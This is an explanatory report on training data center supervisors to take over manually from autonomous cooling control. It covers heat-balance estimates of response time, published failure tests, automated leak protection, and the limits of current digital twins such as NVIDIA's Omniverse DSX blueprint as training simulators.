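# Simulator training for data center operators who must take over from autonomous control

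## What a data center supervisor has to take over

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Servers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so the site must supply power and remove heat continuously. Over the past decade, some operators have given part of the cooling work to autonomous control, software that sets temperatures, pump speeds and the number of chillers running without human approval. The supervisor watches this software and is responsible for manual takeover, which means noticing that the software has failed or stopped, working out what state the plant is in, and running it by hand until it is stable.

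Takeovers of this kind are rare, so supervisors get little practice at them. Airlines and nuclear plants address the same problem with simulator training. Whether simulators could also work for data centers depends first on what supervisors have to take over.

### The power path and the heat path

Electricity from the utility grid passes through transformers to the switchgear, a bank of breakers that connects, disconnects and protects circuits. It then flows through the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), cabinets of power electronics with batteries behind them, and distribution units to the racks, the tall frames that hold the servers. When the grid fails, the batteries immediately power the servers, the backup generators start, and the switchgear moves the load onto the generators. In The Straits Times' *Data centre ‘building doctor’* (2026), Keith Fong, an engineer at a Singapore site,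 says the lights may go out for a split second, but the servers keep running.

Heat leaves through a chain of fluids. In an air-cooled hall, fans pull air over the chips, and air handlers blow the warmed air across coils of chilled water. In a liquid-cooled hall, coolant runs through metal cold plates on the chips to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that passes the heat to the building's own water. Either way that water goes to the chillers, refrigeration machines that push the heat into another water loop. That loop runs out to cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. (Some sites use dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators, instead of towers.)

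*The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025) gives typical figures for recent efficient sites: chilled water leaves the plant at 17 to 20°C and returns 5 to 8 degrees warmer. The heat the water carries is its flow multiplied by its specific heat and the temperature rise, so removing one megawatt takes roughly 30 to 48 liters of water per second. If the pumps stop, the heat stays in the hall. Chillers, pumps and fans all run on electricity, so a power fault soon becomes a cooling fault. The batteries keep the servers running and producing heat, but the chillers have no power until the generators start.

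Most data halls still use air cooling. Liquid cooling typically serves racks that draw more than 50 kilowatts, according to Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies and advises data centers. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), about one operator in seven reported having any racks that dense, and the typical rack averaged about 11 kilowatts.

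### What the staff can see and do

Staff work with this machinery through three kinds of software. The building management system (BMS) covers cooling and ventilation. It shows temperatures, flows, valve positions and alarms, and lets a person change a setpoint (the target value a controller works toward), start or stop a pump, or override a controller. The electrical power monitoring system (EPMS) shows voltages, loads and breaker positions. In many buildings it only monitors, so a person has to go to a breaker to open it. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, which came from utilities and factories, collect readings from many controllers and send commands back. Some sites use one to run the switchgear or the whole central plant. The three kinds of system developed separately, and *Data Center Operations and Intelligence Platforms* (Roth, 2026) describes buyers now asking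 for a single view of building, power and server equipment, which suggests that many supervisors still have to combine the information in their heads.

Some signs of trouble do not appear on screens, either. On a normal day, Fong, one of four team leads in a department of 20, walks more than 10,000 steps over six floors, alert to anything that looks, sounds, smells or feels wrong.

### Fixed sequences, advice and autonomous control

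In a fixed automatic sequence, equipment carries out a rule that people wrote in advance when a condition is met, such as starting the generators when the grid fails. A newer example handles leaks in liquid-cooled halls. In NVIDIA's Mission Control software, operators set policies based on where a leak is and how many devices it affects (NVIDIA, 2026). When a sensor trips, the policy can stop the computing jobs and isolate the machines while the BMS handles power circuits and cooling valves. A supervisor who knows the rule can predict what the plant will do.

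Advisory software analyzes the plant's data and makes suggestions, and a person decides whether to act. In October 2026 the data center company Aligned was deploying one such product, Prism, made by the software firm Phaidra, across its sites. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, 2026) describes Prism as a read-only layer over BMS and EPMS data. It flags early irregularities, helps trace their causes and answers questions in ordinary language, but it cannot operate equipment such as valves.

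In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. Two years later, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that the system was controlling cooling directly. Cooling Post reported that every five minutes the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and picks the one that would use the least energy while satisfying its safety constraints. The site's local controls check the choice and then carry it out. Other firms, including Vigilent, Phaidra and Etalytics, sell products that set cooling parameters automatically, according to Smolaks (2025) in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*. Smolaks knew of no product that automatically reconfigures mechanical and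 electrical equipment. For now, autonomous control in data centers is therefore nearly always limited to cooling, and the power path runs on fixed sequences.

Fixed sequences are practically universal, but autonomous control is still uncommon. In January 2026, Talib wrote in *Nvidia's vision* (2026) that most operators use neither digital twins nor autonomous control systems. A month later, Uptime Institute's *AI automation moves from pilots to early production* (2026) described a small but growing number of operators putting AI features into live systems, for well-defined problems rather than full autonomy. The exceptions are very large companies. In August 2025, Talib listed Google and Meta as live users of AI control for chilled water and Microsoft as running pilots. Because these few companies run so many halls, the share of the world's servers under autonomous control may be well above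 the share of operators who use it.

Surveys of operators' trust in AI and of vendors' products do not settle what kind of control supervisors now oversee. Donnellan and colleagues asked 613 operators which decisions they would allow a properly trained AI system to make. Seventy-one percent would let it analyze sensor data or rank alarms. Only 31% would let it adjust equipment settings within preset limits, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of equipment. Uptime Institute's *The Vendor Perspective* (2026) found that 37% of vendors already offer AI features, with cooling optimization among the leading uses, and that three in four have customers who hesitate over data quality. These results suggest that most supervisors in 2026 still oversee fixed control sequences, perhaps with AI advice on a second screen, although products that would change this are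 already on sale.

### The steps of a manual takeover

When autonomous control fails, an automatic fallback usually takes over before a person does. Google's operators can leave AI control mode at any time, which switches the plant to on-site rules and heuristics, according to 9to5Google. Vigilent told Smolaks that its product goes to full cooling if the AI has a problem. People have to run the plant themselves when the fallback does not trigger or does not help.

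Suppose the sensor on the chilled water supply drifts and reads three degrees too cold. Because the reading is colder than necessary, the software cuts back the chillers, and the actual water warms up.

The supervisor first has to *notice* the problem. The supply temperature reading looks perfect, so no alarm sounds, and the first sign may be a warm aisle somewhere in the hall. The supervisor then has to *diagnose* the fault. It could be in the chiller, the sensor or the software, and the quickest way to tell may be to send someone with a handheld thermometer. Finally, the supervisor has to *choose a mode*. If the fixed sequence reads the same bad sensor, it is better to ignore the sensor and command the chillers by hand, even though falling back to that sequence is the natural move.

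*Acting* may take one click on the BMS. If the controller does not respond, someone who knows which panel, valve or breaker to use has to operate it by hand. *Stabilizing* the plant means staying in control until temperatures stop moving. Water loops respond slowly, so a supervisor who makes a second correction before the first has taken effect will overshoot. Before *handing back* control, the supervisor has to replace the sensor, remove every manual override, and check that the software's data about the plant is accurate. A forgotten override can cause the next incident.

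Talib writes that AI control of chilled water can go wrong through sensor faults, oscillation from poorly tuned algorithms, and a loss of awareness among staff when an opaque model makes the decisions. Loss of awareness can affect every step above, and it was a known problem long before data centers used AI.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, and leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, but automation removes the practice that both duties require.

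A supervisor who takes over needs skill in manual control. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new level with few actions and little overshoot, while novices make it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than in normal operation.

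Diagnosis depends on knowledge, and Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and build it properly only by acting and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice does not last. She suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing right now, which is a shorter-lived kind of knowledge. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it, but an operator called in by an unexpected alarm has to act without it.

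Bainbridge, drawing on wartime and postwar studies of vigilance, wrote that even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must notice when an alarm is broken. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

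Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" recommends that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or train on a simulator if that isn't possible. A very simple simulator can teach how the process basically behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a close replica of the real system. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. The most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may therefore require the most spending on training.

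*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on other people's studies of process plants and flight decks. It reports no experiments of its own and no data center measurements. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three later domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Applying the argument to data centers is an inference, and some parts apply better than others. A cooling supervisor mostly picks setpoints and modes and seldom steers a valve continuously, so losing fine manual control skill probably matters less than losing diagnostic knowledge. A data center can also often switch to full cooling, a fallback that aircraft lack.

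Bainbridge wrote that a process should shut down automatically where that is simple and cheap, and that people matter where the process has to be kept going. Data centers fall into the second, more difficult group because shutting them down is expensive. Of the 77 operators who gave Donnellan and colleagues a cost for their worst recent outage, 71% put it at $100,000 or more. The industry has started to worry about skill decay, and Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that AI tools may expose staff to it.

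### Twins, simulators and drills

A digital twin is a computer model of one facility, built from its design data. A full digital twin also uses the facility's live measurements. NVIDIA's Omniverse DSX, a software blueprint still at the pilot stage, is meant to provide such a model for whole AI sites. Talib notes that staff could use a digital twin to rehearse failures without affecting the running plant.

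To train operators, a digital twin has to be part of a simulator that connects the plant model to the operator's own screens and controls, and lets an instructor set up failures and record what the trainee does. In a data center, this could be a copy of the site's BMS screens driven by a model of its chilled-water plant, with an instructor in the next room who trips a simulated chiller.

A live drill uses the real equipment. For instance, staff open the utility breaker on a planned night and check that the batteries and generators power the building. No other training is more realistic, but a mistake can cut off customers, and few dates are suitable. Fong's team ruled out November 11, the date of a big online sale, because it avoids unnecessary changes and maintenance when customers most need stability.

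Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real plant in its behavior, its controls and the demands it puts on the trainee. A simulator can match in one respect and not in another. For example, it might copy every BMS screen exactly but warm the water in seconds where the real loop takes minutes. A trainee would then learn the correct controls but the wrong timing.

Transfer of training is the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. For example, two shift teams might differ only in that one has rehearsed a chiller trip on the simulator. If that team stabilizes the hall sooner and with fewer errors when a real chiller trips, the difference in performance is the transfer. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that practice makes performance worse, as when a team has learned a valve sequence that the real plant no longer uses.

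## How much time a person has after a failure

A person can take over from failed software only if the plant stays within safe limits for long enough. The time window runs from the failure until equipment shuts down or is damaged. For cooling failures, an energy balance gives a first estimate of the window.

### The heat balance

Let P be the heat the servers produce and Q the heat the cooling system removes, both in kilowatts. Over a short time dt, the hall gains (P − Q) dt kilojoules. Let C, the heat capacity, be the number of kilojoules it takes to warm everything that absorbs this heat by one degree. The heat gained must equal C times the temperature rise dT, so

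dT/dt = (P − Q)/C

In normal operation, the cooling system removes heat at a rate Q equal to the servers' heat output P, so the temperature holds steady. If cooling stops while the batteries keep the servers running, Q falls to zero and P does not change. A hall with heat capacity C that can tolerate a temperature rise of ΔT then reaches its limit after a time of C × ΔT / P.

In a hall of 3,000 cubic meters with 1 MW of servers, the air would warm by about 17°C a minute if nothing else absorbed heat. Air weighs about 1.2 kg per cubic meter and needs about 1 kJ to warm one kilogram by one degree, so warming all the air in the hall by one degree takes about 3,600 kJ. The servers release 1,000 kJ per second, enough to warm the air by about 0.28°C per second. Air that starts at 24°C would pass 32°C, a common upper limit for air entering a server, in about half a minute.

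The example assumes perfectly mixed air and ignores everything solid in the room, so it overstates how fast the hall heats up. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder's *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage* explains that as the air entering a server warms, it carries off less heat, and the chassis and motherboard absorb the rest. The racks in that paper's example draw 4 kW and weigh 545 kg each. A megawatt of such racks weighs about 136 tonnes and, at roughly 0.5 kJ/°C per kilogram, stores 68,000 kJ/°C, which is 19 times as much as the air. If the racks warmed in step with the air, the hall would heat up by less than 1°C a minute. Metal takes time to absorb heat, so the hall warms at close to the air-only rate at first, then slows toward this lower rate. Walls and floors also absorb heat, though they matter less as racks fill the room. The chilled water in the pipes helps only if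 fans and pumps have backup power. Each cubic meter then adds about four seconds per degree of warming in a 1 MW hall.

A liquid-cooled rack has much less around it to absorb the heat. If a 120 kW rack is on a loop with 100 kg of a water and glycol mixture that stores about 3.9 kJ/kg·K, C is 390 kJ/°C and the coolant warms by 10°C in about half a minute. A buffer tank with another 1,000 kg raises C to 4,290 kJ/°C and extends that time to about six minutes, provided the pumps keep running.

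This example puts all the heat into the coolant and ignores the metal of the pipes, so it slightly underestimates the time available. O'Brien writes in *Digital twins* (2025) that AI halls still need air for up to 30% of their cooling. He also expects rack power to rise from about 125 kW to as much as 600 kW by 2028. At 600 kW, the same tank would last 71 seconds. Giving a person 15 minutes on the 120 kW rack would take about 2.8 tonnes of coolant.

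If the pumps stop, the tank no longer helps, because each chip can heat only the metal and the little coolant next to it. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a paper on data centers in space, uses the same equation. A 5 kW module weighing 25 kg warms by 0.4°C per second and uses up a 25°C margin in about a minute. A bare chip weighs far less, so it would warm faster at the same power. According to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*, a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second after its pumps lose power. Vertiv sells backup power for pumps and cites no measurement for that figure.

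In all these cases Q is zero. When autonomous control fails, Q is more likely to be somewhat below P, and the time window grows in proportion as the gap between them shrinks. Suppose the drifting supply sensor from the takeover example leaves the 1 MW hall 100 kW short of cooling. With the racks absorbing heat, the hall warms by about 5°C an hour. The supervisor has more than an hour to act, but may not use it because the screen shows a normal supply temperature and no alarm sounds.

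### Measured and simulated windows

Lin and colleagues simulated a power cut in a 400 kW room of 2,880 cubic meters. Counting only the air, the equation gives about 7°C a minute for that room, which fits their estimate that a hall without cooling could easily heat up by 5°C a minute or more at first. After one minute, the generator started and powered the fans and pumps, and the room cooled until the cold water in the pipes warmed. The temperature then climbed again. The chiller restarted at minute 12, and the room was back within limits at about minute 17. They simulated another room with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates air flow and temperature point by point. Cooling never returned, and after about five minutes the whole room was too hot. The cold aisles became hotter than the hot aisles because the racks drew in their own exhaust.

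The time available depends heavily on a hall's power density. *The heat is on but the CRACs are off*, in Engineered Systems, compares halls after 30 seconds without airflow. A hall at 50 watts per square foot stayed within the allowable range, but in a denser hall the air entering the servers passed 100°F (38°C).

In a test published in 2018, Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues switched off the blower that supplied a closed cold aisle at Binghamton University in New York. The aisle held 242 servers drawing 88 kW. Sensors in the aisle recorded 27°C after 20 to 40 minutes, depending on the server model, but the servers' own inlet sensors recorded it after six to nine minutes. In one model, hot air leaked back inside the case and warmed the inlet sensor, and the processors were cooler than its reading implied.

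The researchers then repeated the failure and opened the aisle doors after five minutes, as a worried technician might. The aisle reached 27°C after 9 to 14 minutes, because the servers had stopped pulling cold air from under the floor. The faulty inlet sensors made opening the doors seem to help, so a supervisor relying on them would have believed the time window had grown when it had shrunk.

Liquid-cooled racks gave much less time in tests at the same university. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) reports how long a rack's processors ran after both coolant pumps were stopped before they throttled, or slowed down to produce less heat. The hottest model lasted 23 seconds at full load with 45°C coolant and 34 seconds with 20°C coolant. It lasted 56 to 82 seconds at a quarter load and five to six minutes when idle.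 Stopping only one pump cut the flow by about a third and had no effect on the servers.

Two years later, *Flow Disruptions and Mitigation in Virtualized Water-Cooled Data Centers*, by Puvvadi, Desu and colleagues, reported 35 seconds with both rack pumps off. When the researchers cut the building's water supply but kept the rack pumps circulating coolant, the server fans took about 30 minutes to reach full speed, and the processors had still not throttled. The loop had absorbed about 2,541 kJ, which was enough to prevent throttling because the rack drew only a few kilowatts. A 120 kW rack would produce that much heat in 21 seconds.

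These measurements come from processors of 80 to 160 watts. In 2025 ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, invited bids for tests on chips of up to 1,000 watts. In its call, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, ASHRAE said that air-cooled servers respond to a loss of cooling over 5 to 10 minutes, against about 30 seconds for liquid-cooled ones, and that nobody had published data on how fast liquid temperatures may safely rise. In October 2023 Uptime Institute (2023) told operators that they could tolerate cooling failures for minutes rather than seconds. But McGlocklin (2026), in *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers*, writes that dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds, "leaving little margin for operator intervention." McGlocklin works for Schneider Electric, which sells cooling equipment, but the Binghamton tests are consistent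 with this claim.

### Batteries, generators and chillers

UPS batteries usually power the servers for a few minutes, which is ample time for a generator to start. ASHRAE describes leaving chillers and pumps off the UPS as current practice, so they must wait for the generator. Tradat and colleagues put that wait at 10 to 20 seconds or longer, Lin and colleagues assumed 60 seconds, and Vertiv writes that 30 seconds is too short for a generator to respond. Processors that throttle after 23 to 35 seconds may do so before the generator starts. Alkharabsheh and colleagues therefore recommended putting the rack pumps on a UPS.

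Chillers take longer than pumps to restart. Trane (2024) advertises that its system is fully running within two minutes of power returning, and says that competing rooftop units can take 15 minutes. The longer the restart, the more cold water a site needs to store. If the water may warm by 10°C, covering a 1 MW load takes about 17 cubic meters for 12 minutes, or about three for two minutes.

*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports simulations by the engineering firm Cundall of a site that loses all mains power. In one scenario, with no UPS for the cooling equipment and no buffer tanks, temperatures passed the limits within seconds. Putting the pumps and fans on a UPS delayed the rise, and adding cold water storage helped most. The model came within 0.2°C of temperatures measured in a live test in October 2025, but the comparison covered only the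 storage tanks, not the servers.

### How long people need

None of these experiments timed a person. The closest figure for people is the 15 to 30 minutes that the process operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves before a shift. A supervisor who is already at the screens and recognizes the alarm should need much less time.

If a supervisor takes one minute to notice a failure, three to diagnose it and one to act, the response takes five minutes. These times are assumptions, and they are optimistic for a site where someone has to carry a thermometer across a six-floor building. Five minutes is about ten times as long as a liquid-cooled rack has after its pumps stop. With the buffer tank, the supervisor would have one minute to spare. In the closed aisle that Tradat and colleagues tested, the supervisor would have 15 minutes or more to spare, provided the doors stay closed. Sites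 could check these assumptions with timed drills, which need no new equipment.

Unclear responsibility for the equipment can also use up time. Uptime Institute reported in June 2026 that facilities staff do not always look after the coolant distribution units, and that facilities and IT teams often have to negotiate the dividing line project by project. A supervisor who must first find out who may touch a pump has less time to act. Few people have handled such a failure outside training. Bruno Berti of NTT Global Data Centers, which has over 200 MW of liquid-cooled capacity, said in DCD's *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* that the company had met no major failures so far.

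With the five-minute assumption, the tasks sort roughly as follows.

| Time window | Typical failure | Who or what can act |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | Coolant pumps stop; coolant leaks near live electronics | Automatic protection |
| 1 to 15 minutes | Chillers stop but pumps run on a buffer tank; fans stop in a dense air-cooled hall | Automatic fallback first, then a supervisor already at the screens who has rehearsed the fault |
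| Over 15 minutes | Cooling falls slightly short; plant needs restarting after an outage | A supervisor, with time to send someone to the equipment |

### What only automatic protection can do

Throttling lowers P in the heat balance. In the test by Puvvadi and colleagues, the processors cut their clock speed from 3.1 GHz to 0.7 GHz when they reached 93°C. This greatly slowed computing but required no action from an operator.

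Leaks also need a fast response, because coolant can destroy electronics that are still within their temperature limits. NVIDIA's Mission Control software, for example, connects the computing cluster's management software to the BMS and monitors for leaks using sensors inside each server tray, along the racks, and around the pipes and coolant distribution units.

NVIDIA's administrator manual gives the default thresholds for responding to leaks. If one or two devices leak, the software powers off only those devices. If three or more leak in one rack, it powers off the whole rack and isolates its electricity and coolant. Further rules apply when at least five devices leak in a row of racks, seven in a room or eleven in a building.

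In NVIDIA's integration guide, when a compute tray leaks, a controller inside it starts a shutdown timer and the cluster software files a ticket for an inspection. When the cluster software detects a leak at rack level, it immediately cuts the output of the rack's power supplies, and the building management system (BMS) opens the rack's breakers and closes the coolant valves on both sides. For a leak affecting a row, the BMS opens the breakers of every rack in the row and stops the row's coolant distribution unit. People do the on-site inspections, including those for failed sensors and false alarms.

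An example log in NVIDIA's *Leak Detection* lists four leak alarms from December 2025 and January 2026. Each cleared within 37 to 108 seconds, before a technician could have reached the rack. Three came from the same machine over three weeks, two from one sensor and one from another. Someone still has to spot that pattern and work out whether the machine has a slow leak or bad sensors.

The BMS also belongs to the customer, and the two systems must use matching names for each rack. A mismatch could close the valves on the wrong rack. A supervisor therefore needs to check after each event that the right breakers and valves moved, and know how to operate them by hand if they did not.

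### What a trained person can do

A supervisor's first task is often to prevent a second failure. Many liquid-cooled halls also depend on air cooling, and *Exploring the impact of CRAH unit partial failure* describes these hybrid systems as vulnerable to cascading failures. Its experiment ran three racks with a combined load of 129 kW on coolant distribution units that release their heat into the room's air. With such units, losing some of the air handlers also warms the coolant, so the chips may throttle if the supervisor treats the warm room as a minor air problem.

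*Load shedding* means stopping or moving computing work to reduce P. Puvvadi and colleagues automated it for when the building's water stops. Moving virtual machines to other racks in groups of four took 11 to 37 seconds per machine on average, depending on the workload. Moving them all at once took 3 to 20 minutes per machine, because they competed for the same network and disks. Software can move the work, but somebody has to decide beforehand which customers' work moves first and which can stop.

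*Restart order* matters because a plant that has been off is no longer in the state its designers assumed. Wild describes cases in Sydney where the returning water was so hot that it caused excess pressure in the chillers, which shut down again minutes after starting. Staff met a related problem in Microsoft's 2023 Azure outage in the same city. Vertiv writes that pump motors draw 1.2 to 1.5 times their normal current at startup and can trip a UPS designed for servers. Starting the pumps one after another avoids a combined surge. A restart in the wrong order can turn a short outage into a long one, and the supervisor usually has several minutes to get it right.

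*Recovery* takes the longest. Lin and colleagues point out that the hall cools back down only if cooling capacity Q exceeds the load P. Suppose the air and racks of the 1 MW hall have warmed by 10°C and the plant can remove 1.1 MW. Removing the stored heat with the 100 kW surplus takes about two hours. If the supervisor sheds 200 kW of computing, the surplus triples and the hall recovers in about 40 minutes.

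## Facility digital twins: what they contain and how accurate they are

The heat balance treats a whole hall as being at one temperature. A supervisor who loses an air handler also needs to know which racks will overheat first and whether the neighboring units can make up the lost cooling. Vendors build facility digital twins to answer questions like these. A twin is usually a collection of separate models that share one description of the building.

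### The parts of a twin

The shared description starts with geometry, which shows where everything stands but contains no physics. Many vendors now store it in OpenUSD, a 3D scene format that Pixar developed. Talib explains that the format lets architects, engineers and operators work on the same model. The files stack in layers, so a cooling engineer can move a pump in a new layer without altering the architect's original.

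*Equipment models*, which NVIDIA calls SimReady assets, attach engineering data to the shapes. In NVIDIA's *SimReady Assets for DSX Digital Twins*, the example file for a GB300 rack with 72 AI chips has 27 properties, including 116 kW of liquid cooling and 19.3 kW of air cooling. The file for a Vertiv coolant distribution unit has 81, including curves of cooling capacity and pump flow. Markers on each model show where pipes, cables and air openings connect. Most of the properties in the published examples are ratings for equipment running steadily. How fast a rack heats up after a failure also depends on its heat capacity, which a modeler could estimate from the weight listed in every file.

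*Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) software* models the air by dividing the room into small cells and solving the equations of fluid motion in each one. An engineer enters the layout, the heat from each server, the fan flows and the supply temperatures, and the software calculates the temperature, pressure and air speed throughout the room. A steady-state run gives the pattern the air settles into. Simulating a failure requires a transient run, which follows the air through time and takes more computing.

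Modeling every pipe this way would take too long, so engineers usually represent liquid loops with a *flow-network model*, which has one flow and one temperature for each stretch of pipe. It calculates the flow, pressure and temperature in each branch from pump curves, pipe sizes, valve positions and heat loads. O'Brien notes that a flow-network model from Cadence, an engineering software company, can help size the buffer tank for a cooling failure.

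Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, modeled the cooling of Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Its main water loop has three active branches. For each one, the temperature of the returning water is

T_return = T_supply + Q / (f × m × c)

where Q is the heat the branch picks up, m is the total water flow, f is the branch's share of that flow, and c is the specific heat of water. A branch that gets a quarter of a 200 kg/s flow and picks up 3 MW returns its water about 14°C warmer.

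*Electrical models* calculate how current divides among the paths from the grid to the racks, how large a current a short circuit would cause, and when each breaker should trip. They can work on much shorter timescales than thermal models. *AI-accelerated digital twins* (O'Brien, 2026) gives the example of software from AVEVA, a subsidiary of Schneider Electric, that analyzes the power AI chips draw in every half-cycle (8 to 10 milliseconds) of the alternating current.

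*Live data* can come from the BMS and SCADA systems, which supply temperatures, settings and fault records, and from inventory software, which lists the servers in each rack. Engineers can then start a simulation from the plant's current state and check its predictions against what happened. But O'Brien finds that the new twins for AI sites have so far drawn on static sources such as design drawings and product databases.

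### Faster simulations

Most operators have used CFD only for planning and design because it was slow and expensive. In June 2025 Cadence, which sells the software, reported that a cooling simulation of a data center took 8 hours and 15 minutes on Intel Xeon Gold 5120 processors. A more advanced version ran in under 10 minutes on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, 48 times faster, according to O'Brien. Intel launched the Xeon processors in 2017, so part of the gain comes from comparing old hardware with new.

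A training simulator must compute each minute of a failure in a minute or less, because a trainee who starts a pump or opens a door changes what happens next. Its developers could calculate a scripted failure in advance and replay it, but they can't do that for the effects of every action a trainee might take.

Surrogate models are one way to avoid the long run times of computational fluid dynamics (CFD) simulations. In *AI-driven Thermal-aware Data Center Capacity Planning*, Li, Fenton and colleagues (2026) built one at Cadence for a small raised-floor room with 32 cabinets. They ran 1,000 CFD simulations with randomly varied server power and fan speeds, then spent about five hours training a neural network on most of the results. The network predicted the air temperature at the cabinet inlets in 9 milliseconds, compared with about 25 minutes for CFD.

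On cases held back from training, the surrogate's predictions differed from CFD by 0.23°C on average, but the worst error was 12.11°C. Large errors matter most to a supervisor, because a single hot spot can shut down a rack. Li and colleagues also asked which of four cabinets should take a new load. The surrogate ranked the cabinets in the same order as CFD but predicted temperatures 1.8 to 3.3°C too low for all four. That is accurate enough for a planner looking for the coolest spot, but a trainee would think the hall has more margin than it does.

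An earlier surrogate from Hewlett Packard Enterprise predicts temperatures throughout the room. Sarkar, Guillen-Perez and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fast 3D Surrogate Modeling for Data Center Thermal Management* that it was 20,000 times faster than conventional CFD. According to Li and colleagues, its largest error ranged from 4 to 20°C, depending on the version.

These comparisons measure how closely a surrogate reproduces CFD results, not how closely CFD matches a real room. Surrogates are also limited by the cases they are trained on. NVIDIA's *Thermal and airflow surrogate model for Datacenter design* describes a network that predicts temperature and airflow in a hot aisle, the corridor into which servers blow their exhaust. The network was trained only on steady-state simulations at maximum load. It can help a designer choose an aisle's width, but its training data don't cover how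 the aisle heats up after the fans stop.

### The Omniverse DSX Blueprint

NVIDIA's blueprint combines these parts in one package of sample files and code. Its *Overview* lists the geometry of a 50-acre reference site, including the compute building and support infrastructure. It also lists a web application for viewing the site, sample configurations for two types of NVIDIA rack, a CFD simulation of a hot aisle, and a simulation of electrical loads. NVIDIA intends the package as a starting point for developers and warns that it is "not a turn-key application."

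NVIDIA's *User Interface Walkthrough* describes three exercises. In one, the user compares the energy use and cost of two racks, using figures that NVIDIA labels "hardcoded demo data." In the thermal test, colors from blue (25°C) to red (45°C) show temperatures in the 3D hall, and the hot areas spread as the user moves a heat-load slider from normal toward failure. In the power test, the user switches off up to four remote power panels (the cabinets that distribute electricity to the racks) and raises the load until the remaining panels turn purple to mark an overload. Other settings simulate the loss of a utility feed or a gas turbine.

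The thermal and electrical results do not change the efficiency and cost figures. The simulation features are built on Kit-CAE, a toolkit that reads and displays data from sensors, surrogates and other companies' solvers, as NVIDIA's *Kit-CAE User Guide* explains. The detailed physics comes from partners' software. Mechanical engineers use Cadence's tools for heat, and electrical engineers use tools from ETAP, another Schneider Electric subsidiary.

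### What is on sale, in pilots and announced

Several of the partners' products are already on sale. Cadence sells a CFD design tool and a twin that customers can synchronize with their BMS. O'Brien reported in April 2025 that Compass Datacenters was using twin software from Siemens to design, test and assemble 1,500 prefabricated electrical units over five years. AVEVA (2026) offers liquid-cooling network simulation, a system that collects operating data, and control-room screens, and is integrating them into the blueprint. Equipment makers including Siemens, Schneider Electric and Vertiv also supply SimReady models of their products, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness.

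Most pilot projects involve control software. Phaidra says it cut sudden rises in chip temperature by 75 to 80% on one of the cloud company CoreWeave's GB200 clusters. Emerald AI, a startup that adjusts computing to the needs of the power grid, ran a five-day trial on 96 chips in London. O'Brien reports that the cluster cut its power use by 30% in under 40 seconds after an emergency signal, but that nobody published the effect on lower-priority work.

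Other features are still to come. AVEVA plans to add software that detects anomalies in live readings. Vertiv's twin of its prefabricated SmartRun infrastructure is for configuring and checking systems before construction, the first phase of a plan that extends to commissioning and operation (Davison, 2026, *Vertiv debuts converged physical infrastructure digital twin for NVIDIA Omniverse DSX*). In April 2025, O'Brien listed SCADA equipment controls among the things partners would simulate in the future. These may be the most important addition for training, because a trainee needs to see how the controls respond.

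Nearly all of these claims come from companies with something to sell. NVIDIA makes chips for both AI data centers and the simulations. Schneider Electric, Siemens and Vertiv sell power and cooling equipment, Cadence sells the simulation software, and Phaidra sells the control agents. O'Brien points out this commercial interest and warns that hype makes it hard to tell which applications are worth taking beyond a pilot.

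### What the blueprint lacks as a trainer

NVIDIA's download page, *Omniverse DSX Blueprint for AI Factories* (2026), lists only one release, version 2.1 of May 6, 2026. The accompanying dataset is for demonstration, not production use. In October, NVIDIA's *Developing an AI Factory Digital Twin with an Agent-Assisted Workflow* (2026) still presented the blueprint as reference assets, sample scripts and workflows, and added material on AI agents that help developers lay out a campus.

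A supervisor could use this package to learn which power panels back each other up, but not to rehearse a manual takeover. The user sees a 3D scene with menus instead of the BMS pages, trends and alarm list a supervisor would see. The walkthrough has no controls for opening a valve, starting a standby chiller or overriding a setpoint, and NVIDIA does not describe a model of the logic that would do these things automatically. A trainee therefore could not practice the case of the drifting supply sensor, where the main difficulty is working out what the controls are doing and why.

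The heat-load slider also doesn't show how long the water takes to warm; moving it replaces one temperature pattern with another. The blueprint's NVIDIA catalog card describes a playable simulation in which rack power ramps up and the hot aisle's temperature responds in real time. That simulation follows a change in workload, and the card describes no way for the user to intervene in a failure as it develops.

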